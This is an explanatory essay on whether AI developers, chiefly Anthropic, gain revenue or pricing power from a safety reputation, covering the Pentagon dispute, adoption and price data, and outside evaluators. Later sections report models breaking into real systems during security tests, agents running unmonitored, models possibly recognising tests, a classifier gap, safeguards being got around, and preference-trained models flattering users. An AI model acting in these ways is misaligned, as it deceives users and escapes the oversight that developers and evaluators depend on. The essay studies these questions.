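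The suspension's direct cost was probably small. At July's rate of use, Fable would have brought in about 11% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $100 million for each week it was unavailable. Many customers could use another Claude model instead. The suspension began in the second quarter, when revenue was still growing fastest. About 1.4% more of Ramp's firms paid Anthropic at the end of June than in May, and Kharazian thought the controversy might strengthen Anthropic's appeal to businesses.

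Lasting harm to sales is harder to rule out. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders similar orders could follow. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, predicted another standoff within weeks of the first, and Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would gradually leave. Ramp covers only American businesses, so its figures would not show a loss of foreign customers.

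The order is also poor evidence for or against the commercial value of a safety reputation. Customers learned from it that Anthropic's model was powerful enough to frighten the government, that someone had got around its safeguards, and that they could lose access to it overnight.

Of these explanations, model quality and price best fit what happened over the summer. They account for both OpenAI's gains and Anthropic's slowdown, neither of which Anthropic's reputation prevented.

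### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic's reputation changed within days over an issue unrelated to how well Claude worked. A dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had put a $200 million Pentagon contract at stake, and on 27 February President Trump banned federal agencies from using its software over the dispute. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026).

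The decision ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred all defence contractors from using its models (Kahn, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The government officially designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), but a judge soon temporarily blocked the designation. In August, the district court sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. Anthropic lost in the appeals court in September and has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

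#### The business lost

Anthropic has not published a figure for its losses. Business Standard reports that the company's prospectus says only that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the two decisions. The one known amount is the $200 million contract. Even if all of it had been due within a year, that would have been $50 million a quarter, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The order to contractors could have cost Anthropic much more, since large defence companies employ many programmers, but no public source says how many of them stopped using Claude.

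A small increase in sales would have been enough to replace the contract. Second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, so if the dispute raised it by 2%, Anthropic took in more than $200 million in extra revenue in those three months alone.

#### The response of consumers and businesses

Consumers reacted at once. On Saturday 28 February, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz said they had started using Claude. The blog post *Anthropic's Rise* (2026) reports that the number of people removing ChatGPT from their phones rose by 295% in a day.

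The percentage means that removals rose to nearly four times their usual number, which may still have been a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that day. OpenAI had also started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users that month, which had annoyed people for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

Business adoption also accelerated in March, when Anthropic gained 6.3 points among Ramp's firms, its largest monthly rise on record. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's designation. The gains shrank to 3.8 points in April and 2.5 in May, slightly less than in January. Any surge the dispute caused among businesses lasted about two months.

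The share of Ramp's firms paying OpenAI fell only slightly, from 35.9% in January to 35.2% in March. It fell another 2.9 points in April, but the recalculation in May casts doubt on that drop. Some firms may have moved work to Claude without closing their OpenAI accounts.

More companies seem to have begun relying on Anthropic alone. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found in May that 52% of the firms using either developer used both. That finding and April's adoption figures imply that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, down from 79% in January. Either a boycott of OpenAI or a wave of first-time buyers who needed only one supplier and thought Claude was better could explain the drop.

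#### How far the dispute explains the surge

In Ramp's analysis of the February data, Kharazian argued that reputation was helping Anthropic's sales. He considered its Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and ahead on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of contests with OpenAI for first-time buyers and had more demand than it could serve. Businesses normally choose the cheaper of two similar products, so he suggested that Claude had become "cool", pointing to the backlash over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

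The backlash cannot have produced February's results, because OpenAI announced its agreement late on 27 February, when only one full day of the month remained. Some buyers may have admired Anthropic's stand while the argument was still building, but the shift to Anthropic among first-time buyers was almost complete before the Pentagon acted. Anthropic's share of their spending rose from 40% in early December to half in early January. It won about 70% of contests in February and took 73% of spending in mid-March. These measures differ slightly, but the backlash could explain only a few percentage points of the rise.

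New models also make the comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, at about the same time as OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Menlo Ventures, agents overtook human users on OpenRouter that month, and their traffic has since grown 37-fold. A company that started paying for Claude in March might have done so because of the news about the Pentagon or because its programmers had spent February trying the new agents.

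It is also uncertain which part of Anthropic's reputation customers were rewarding. Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company", and some customers surely switched to show what they thought of him. Kharazian compared the choice of an AI model to the colour of message bubbles on a phone, which people treat as a sign of who they are. Customers who bought Claude as a political gesture would have little reason to leave if Anthropic skipped a safety test. The risk of losing them would therefore not push Anthropic to keep its safety promises, though it might push Anthropic to keep refusing to help with mass surveillance.

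A few weeks later, Anthropic gave buyers a clearer example of restraint by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Its gain among Ramp's firms was smaller in April than in March. That month's outages and usage limits could have hidden a benefit, but there is no sign of one in the figures.

### How much each explanation can account for

According to Ramp's original figures, which it later recalculated, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by 20.1 percentage points between October 2025 and April 2026. Half of that rise had happened by the end of February, one day after the backlash began.

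How much the dispute added in March and April depends on how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. If Anthropic had kept gaining 4.9 points a month, as in February, it would have reached 34.2% in April, so the dispute added almost nothing to the actual 34.4%. If its gains had fallen back to January's 2.8 points, it would have reached only 30%, so the dispute added 4.4 points, or just over a fifth of the six-month rise. Crediting the dispute with February's acceleration as well would raise its contribution to about a third of the rise, but that assumes buyers responded mostly before the Pentagon acted and that Opus 4.6 had little effect on them. Without the dispute, the outages might have slowed growth to less than 2.8 points a month, in which case the dispute added more than 4.4 points.

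The effect on revenue could be larger or smaller than this. Most of Ramp's firms spend very little on AI, so thousands of new customers might add almost no revenue. But Kharazian describes Anthropic's early supporters as engineers and enthusiasts, and a few of them at technology companies that spend heavily on AI could bring in more revenue than all the rest.

The dispute explains less of Anthropic's growth over the longer period. Anthropic's share in Menlo's estimates rose by 43 points between 2023 and September 2026, and 28 of those points came before the end of 2025. If the dispute caused a fifth of the remaining 15, it accounts for three of the 43 points. Computing supply explains none of the rise, because the shortage limited Anthropic's sales. The data rule and the June suspension also hindered its growth.

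That leaves Anthropic's models and any steady trust in the company to explain most of the rise. Comparing dates cannot fully separate the two, because a constant preference for the more careful developer would be present before and after every release. That preference might have made each good model sell better than it would have under another developer's name. But Anthropic had the same trust in December 2025, when first-time buyers still spent more on OpenAI, and in September 2026, when OpenAI passed Anthropic on OpenRouter. The trust was therefore too weak to outweigh an ordinary change in which developer had the better or cheaper model.

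## Whether customers pay more for the same capability

Trust in Anthropic might still let it charge a little more than its rivals for equal work, but a high price alone is not evidence of this. Businesses that chose Fable 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the price, for example, may have been paying for a more capable model. Ramp judged even that extra performance "not worth the price tag".

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The model and the developer are the same in both modes, so customers who choose the fast mode are paying extra for speed rather than for trust in the developer.

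A shortage of computing power can also raise prices, because a developer that cannot serve everyone has no reason to offer a discount. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell.

Some prices may be too low to show what buyers would pay. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market do not cover the cost of running the models and that private lenders fund the gap. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also describes AI use as still partly subsidised. A developer that sells cheaply to win customers could have a valuable reputation without yet charging for it.

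Then there is habit, since customers may keep paying for a model that would take weeks to replace.

The test for a safety premium is the price difference that remains between developers after accounting for capability, speed, shortages of computing power and customers' habits. That difference is only an upper limit on the premium, because it also includes whatever else buyers like about a developer, such as its customer support or its politics.

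### Estimating what a developer's name is worth

Economists measure such differences with a hedonic regression, which explains a product's price by its features. Applied to houses, it can estimate how much an extra bedroom adds to the price when floor area and location stay the same. For AI models, each row of data would be one model in one month, and the equation could be

**ln(*price*) = *a* + *b* × *capability* + *c* × *speed* + *month* + *developer* + *error*.**

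The logarithm makes each effect a percentage instead of a fixed number of dollars. The *month* term accounts for anything that raises or lowers all prices at once, such as a chip shortage. The *developer* term measures how much the developer's name adds to the price. If OpenAI is the baseline and Anthropic's term is 0.10, Anthropic charges about 10.5% more than OpenAI for a model with the same features, because *e*^0.10 is about 1.105.

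A developer's term would still include the effect of any shortage at that developer. It would also include the effect of customers' habits, unless the researcher used only the prices that first-time buyers paid.

The result also depends on how capability is measured. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One component, worth 5% of the total, rewards models for not making things up. A regression that uses this index would therefore count some of a developer's reliability as capability and understate what buyers pay for reliability. It would not understate what they pay for restraint in this way, because the index does not measure restraint.

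It is harder to separate the effect of a developer's safety reputation from that of the rest of its reputation. A researcher could use each developer's safety grade in place of its name, but the *AI Safety Index* covers only nine companies, which differ in many other ways. It would be better to follow the same developers over time and check whether their prices fell relative to those of equally capable models after their grades fell. With two sets of grades a year, this would take several years.

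*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of API use on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, comes close to comparing prices at equal capability. It finds that open-source models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, so buyers of closed models pay about ten times as much.

Competition is a simpler explanation for the tenfold price gap between closed and open-weight models than a safety premium, although closed developers generally have better safety grades. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, while the developer of a closed model sets its own price. The gap also doesn't show whether buyers pay more for one closed developer's models than for another's.

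### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell one model for the hardest work and a cheaper one for everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as the one for everyday work. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most coding and knowledge work. The table gives list prices per million tokens and scores from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

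| Model | Developer | Input price | Output price | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | Highest of all models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | 57 |

Anthropic charges no premium for the hardest work. Its model ranks above OpenAI's but has the same list price. Competition seems to have made the prices match. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% on 9 November, which put it below GPT-6 Astra's. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable.

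For everyday work, Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sol and scores two points higher. OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of what two points are worth. Astra scores five points more than Sol and costs four times as much, and the developer's name cannot explain the difference because OpenAI sells both. If every point multiplies the price by the same factor, that factor is the fifth root of four, or about 1.32. Two points then multiply the price by 1.74, so a model as capable as Opus 5.5 should cost $3.48 per million input tokens. Anthropic charges $4, a premium of 15%.

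By the same calculation, Fable is sold at a discount even though its price equals Astra's. If Fable leads Astra by one point, OpenAI's pricing scale implies an input price of $10.56 for Fable, and Anthropic charges 24% less. If customers were generally willing to pay more for Anthropic's name, that should have raised the prices of both its models.

The 15% premium also changes a lot with small errors in the scores. Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October and 59 in November. If its true score is 58, the premium is 52%, and if it is 60, Anthropic is selling Opus at a 13% discount. The calculation also relies on one company's two prices to measure what capability is worth to everyone.

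Google and SpaceXAI are harder to fit into this comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, between Opus 5.5 and Astra, but in early November only selected customers could use it. Gemini 4 Argon, which was generally available, had scored 50 in October. PitchBook called SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 "the best value on paper" but the worst choice for companies to build on, because SpaceXAI had few products for businesses. A discount on Grok could therefore reflect the shortage of business products instead of a poor safety reputation.

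#### Disagreement over capability

The choice of test can reverse the result. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored Fable five points higher on an earlier version of its index, which would mean Anthropic was charging too little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led by 166 to 164 on a rival index from the research institute Epoch AI, so by that measure Anthropic was charging slightly too much.

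Lee puts Fable ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. That score may matter more than the overall one, since Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

The same uncertainty applies to November's models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two models with similar index scores may therefore differ considerably in usefulness at work, and some of an apparent premium may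 be payment for usefulness that the tests don't measure.

#### The price of a finished task

Models need very different numbers of tokens to complete the same task. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had the same token prices and scored about the same on Artificial Analysis' coding index, but Astra cost less than half as much per task. Companies that used Fable 5 for that work therefore paid more for about the same capability, though many buyers seem to have noticed, since Astra overtook Fable in Ramp's spending chart that month.

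A model with more expensive tokens can also cost less per task. Franzen reports that in a coding test, Fable 5.2 at its "high" effort setting cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, though its tokens were half the price. At Fable's maximum setting, the cost rose to $44.70 and the score was lower than at the next setting down.

AI agents reread the same material many times, and developers charge less for input they have stored, or "cached", from an earlier request. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million cached tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40. If an agent uses a million tokens, of which 95% are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output, the job costs $0.91 with Fable and $1.10 with Astra, excluding the charge for storing the material. Fable is then 17% cheaper, even though the two models have the same headline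 prices.

These comparisons all leave out the discounts that large customers may negotiate, and differences in support, coding tools and data rules. They also leave out any extra sales that Anthropic's reputation brings.

### How buyers respond to price

If customers valued a developer's carefulness highly, they would stay with it when a rival offered similar capability for less. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) is the best public record of how customers respond to cheaper models. It covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026.

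From early January to late November, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% and the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold, so spending grew 8.4-fold. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, each 1% fall in price would have raised use by about 2.2%. But agents also improved greatly over the year, which would have increased demand even if prices had not fallen.

The average price is also misleading because it falls as agents do more of the work, even if no developer changes its prices. Agents use far more cached input than human users do, and cached input costs about an eighth as much as new input. In early January, the average price per million tokens was $1.00 for agents and $0.82 for human users. By the week of 9 November, it was $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for human users.

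Buyers' choice between open-weight and closed models is more informative. Tunguz (2025), writing about an earlier OpenRouter study, noted that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper but had held a steady share of about 22 to 25% of use. The study's researchers described buyers' response to price as weak. Open-weight models' share of tokens then rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

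OpenRouter attributes the change to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents. These models had long been cheaper, and their makers had not become known for caution. Buyers had apparently stayed with closed models because they were better, and many moved work elsewhere once that advantage shrank. SpaceXAI's reputation did not keep these buyers away either. Its Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025, with about 12% of all tokens.

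Closed models still received almost three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter in November 2026. They accounted for only 22 to 27% of tokens, so buyers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Customers will pay much more for a closed model for some work, but OpenRouter's totals do not show how much of the extra money is for capability and how much is for trust.

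OpenRouter's customers are also unusually sensitive to price, according to YipitData. It reports that large companies buying through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds still strongly preferred leading models, even though cheaper ones were available there. These companies are the most likely to pay for safety, but their preference for leading models helps OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Menlo Ventures' figures for American businesses show a smaller gap. According to 岳, the average price per million tokens was about $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, a little over five times as much. This gap almost exactly explains why open-weight models had 19% of use but only 4% of spending, since at those prices 19% of tokens would account for 4.2% of the money. The open-weight price had fallen by about two-thirds in a year.

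Menlo's averages mix simple tasks with difficult ones, so the $0.57 difference is not a premium for equal capability. Chinese models received 89% of businesses' spending on open-weight models, although DeepSeek had a failing safety grade. Some companies may have demanded a discount because of that grade, but open-weight models are generally cheap, so it is impossible to tell.

Prices are also changing too fast for a small premium to be visible. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month in the autumn. The most advanced models took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%, so the fall was not simply the result of customers switching to cheaper models. In the earlier worked example, a 1.2% premium was enough to make a developer keep a cheap promise. At Menlo's average price for closed models, that premium is less than one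 cent per million tokens.

Kharazian expects SpaceXAI's growth to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. If customers will pay much more for a careful developer, Anthropic should be able to charge more than SpaceXAI does for an equally capable Grok. If they won't, Anthropic will have to match SpaceXAI's prices, as OpenAI matched Fable's.

### Measuring the premium by experiment

An experiment can keep capability equal by selling the same product under different names. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports such a test. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new names without a track record. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

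A premium of about 8% of revenue would be substantial for an AI developer. In the earlier worked example, the threat of losing that much was enough to make a promise worth keeping, even though keeping it cost 10% of revenue. But in a second eBay experiment, new sellers with one or two negative reviews received no less for their postcards than new sellers with none. eBay buyers also pay for protection against personal loss, such as a parcel that never arrives, so the premium is a better guide to the value of data security than to the value of restraint.

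In AI, the equivalent of the postcards is an open-weight model that several companies host. Many such models are sold this way through OpenRouter, where the number of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in a year. If customers paid more to use the same model through a host known for protecting data, capability could not be the reason, though a researcher would still have to account for differences in speed and outages. This comparison would measure the reputation of the host rather than that of the model's developer.

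Researchers could test what customers would pay for promises about restraint by adapting the bidding method from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised models. In that study, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Two of the models had extra training on people's preferences, one received a description of the user, and one was a generic model. After each set of conversations, participants ranked and rated the models and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

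Participants did not know who had made the models, so those bids measured the value of a model's behaviour, not of its developer's reputation. Behaviour that people like is also not always safe. Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred the models with extra training to the other two, but that these models also flattered users more and did more to encourage a relationship with them.

A safety version would instead keep the model the same and change what participants know about its seller. Each participant would bid for several subscriptions to one model. The sellers would vary at random in whether they kept conversations private, published error rates or had pledged to withhold dangerous models. The average difference between bids with and without the pledge would be the premium for restraint, separate from the premiums for data security and reliability. To avoid deceiving participants,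 the researchers could recruit sellers that actually made different promises.

People don't have to pay hypothetical bids, so they may exaggerate them. The researchers could make the bids real by drawing a price at random after each one. Someone who bid $5 would buy the subscription for $3 if that were the price drawn, and would buy nothing if the price were $6. Bidders would then do best to bid what the subscription is worth to them, because a higher bid could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a bargain.

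The researchers could then announce that one seller had dropped its pledge and let participants bid again. The fall in bids would measure the forfeitable premium directly. The fall might exceed the original premium for the pledge if participants also lost trust in the seller's data security.

A smaller premium takes more participants to detect. Suppose bids average $5 a week and the difference between one person's bids for two sellers has a standard deviation of $3. Researchers would then need about 440 people, fewer than took part in *PRISM-X*, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% premium at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1.2% premium would take nearly 20,000 people.

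Individual subscribers would also be the wrong people to ask about most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, which comes from a small number of companies that spend heavily on AI. The researchers would need bids on real contracts from the people who choose models for those companies.

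## Whether a safety lapse is noticed and punished

Nobody has tested how customers respond when told that a seller has dropped its pledge, but two events in 2026 are rough substitutes for that experiment. In February, Anthropic openly weakened its main safety policy. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Either event could cost Anthropic money only if customers heard about it and cared enough to spend less.

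### What customers can see

Customers notice unreliability most easily because they experience it when they use a model. A company that sends a model a million questions a year will soon learn whether it makes 1,000 serious errors or 500. Customers still miss some faults. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, one agent failed to report a deleted file.

Data security is harder to judge. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the customer may not learn of the theft for months, if ever. But the customer can audit its supplier beforehand, and a leak may cause a loss that the victim can try to trace to its source.

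Restraint over catastrophic risks is the hardest part of safety to observe. It is close to a pure example of what economists call a credence quality, which buyers cannot judge even after using a product. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 0.2% chance. A customer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only 50.25%.

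Even the developer may not notice its own lapses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to stop people using Claude for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and when it did, it had to raise its earlier assessment of that risk, though still to no higher than "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures from the same document, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run inside the company without monitoring or restrictions, and that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A bank using Claude to process invoices could not have detected any of this.

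Changes to a published safety pledge are easier to notice than most lapses, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Customers can therefore react when a developer openly drops a pledge, but they may never find out if it secretly breaks one.

### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators with access to a developer's internal records can check information that customers cannot see. The most important such evaluator at Anthropic is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses whether Anthropic had shown that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic never intended.

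Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any damage. The weaknesses it concedes include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

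Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

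If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk grows with each improvement that customers pay for, which is a problem for customers who want to reward safety. Yet Jurkovic and colleagues did not find that Anthropic had broken a promise, so a purchasing department that read the review would have no obvious reason to cancel a contract.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

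Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced wider access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR would get access like an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and fewer rights to publish.

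Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

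METR's access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private versions that no customer could have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future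 models.

Outside review had already led to changes once that year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review because it expected a revised public version.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

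Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator that can publish can damage a developer's reputation without it. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the greater worry, because those who fear losing it may soften their conclusions. METR's autumn reviews were critical enough to suggest that it had not softened its conclusions much, but outsiders cannot check what the redactions removed.

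In the earlier example, if evaluators raised the yearly chance of exposing a broken promise from 5% to 25%, the premium needed to secure a promise worth $1 billion a year would fall from $4.0 billion to $0.8 billion. This assumes customers act on what the evaluators publish.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

A developer could have a reason to invest in safety even if accidents never damaged its reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the penalty or loses the traveller's trust. The developer is not liable, and its reputation does not suffer.

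The developer first decides how much safety training to do, and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they all compete for travellers. An agency's cost per unit sold is

***c* = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.**

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes the developer's general data less useful than the agency's own. The term *b* is the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* determines how quickly they fall. The term *a* covers all other costs.

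Each agency adds data until one more example would cost more than it saves. Suppose that point is a combined safety level of 100. If the developer's data contribute 40, the agency adds 60. If they contribute 60, the agency adds only 40. The product is equally safe either way, but in the second case the agency spends less on training and will pay a higher fee for the model. The developer therefore profits from making its model safer even though it doesn't pay for accidents.

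The developer gets only part of the saving, though. Suppose an upgrade would cost the developer $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If bargaining splits each saving equally between the developer and the agency, the developer would collect only $5 million and wouldn't make the upgrade, even though it would save the agencies $10 million in total.

The shortfall can be larger than the split of savings suggests. As long as the agencies still do some training, the developer uses a fraction *s*^(1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*)) of the data that would maximise everyone's combined profit, where *s* is its share of each saving. If *s* and *ρ* are both one half, it uses a quarter of that amount. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token, which is how developers mostly charge business customers.

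Making the developer liable would not necessarily help. If a regulator only moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer passes the cost back through higher fees and no one changes how much they invest. New penalties help more if training can prevent the accidents, but they also reduce the profits from investing.

The agencies in Tsoy's model know how much safety training they are buying. If they could not observe it, they would pay the same fee whatever the developer did, and in a single round of bargaining the developer would do best to spend only the minimum on it. The model therefore describes reliability well, since customers can test it, but describes data security less well.

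Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. But if a customer bears none of the cost of a type of accident, *b* is zero for that accident, and the customer will pay nothing extra to prevent it. The developer would then need another reason to take care, such as fear for its own reputation.

A developer has less reason to fear damage to its reputation when its competitors share that damage. In 1979, a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant harmed the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that a comparable AI accident would harm the reputation of all AI developers, which gives each of them too little reason to prevent one.

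For example, suppose an accident would cost five developers $20 billion each in lost business. A precaution that lowers its probability by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the industry, but only $200 million to the developer that pays for it. If the precaution costs $500 million, no developer will take it for profit alone. A developer that takes it anyway also protects four competitors that paid nothing, so careless companies can benefit from trust that others pay to maintain.

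The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge a risk and go ahead with something dangerous. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A careful developer could lose its customers' trust because of another developer's mistake, so it has less reason to spend money on earning that trust.

Customers do sometimes tell developers apart. After the Pentagon dispute, many people deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. The shared-reputation problem is therefore more serious when an accident makes people afraid of AI in general than when they blame a single company.

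Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to watch them. Trout expects this to achieve most where market forces are weakest, in catastrophes that hurt people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

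### Sales before and after two lapses

The table uses Ramp's counts of the businesses that pay each developer. For the policy revision, it compares January and February with March and April. For the break-ins, it compares June and July with August and September.

| Lapse | Developer | Change over the two months before | Change over the two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy revision, February | Anthropic | +7.7 points | +10.0 points |
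| Policy revision, February | OpenAI | About −2.8 points | About −1.7 points |
| Break-ins disclosed, July | Anthropic | +2.5 points | About +0.2 points |
| Break-ins disclosed, July | OpenAI | About +0.2 points | About +0.9 points |

#### The policy revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed it to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Version 3.0, adopted on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports. Anthropic kept the freedom to change the policy.

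*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed the revision among actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological questions aggressively, far outweighed Calvin's list.

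The revision weakened Anthropic's promise but made its conduct easier to inspect, because METR reviews the new risk reports. A customer who cared about restraint could reasonably have disliked the weaker promise but welcomed the easier inspection.

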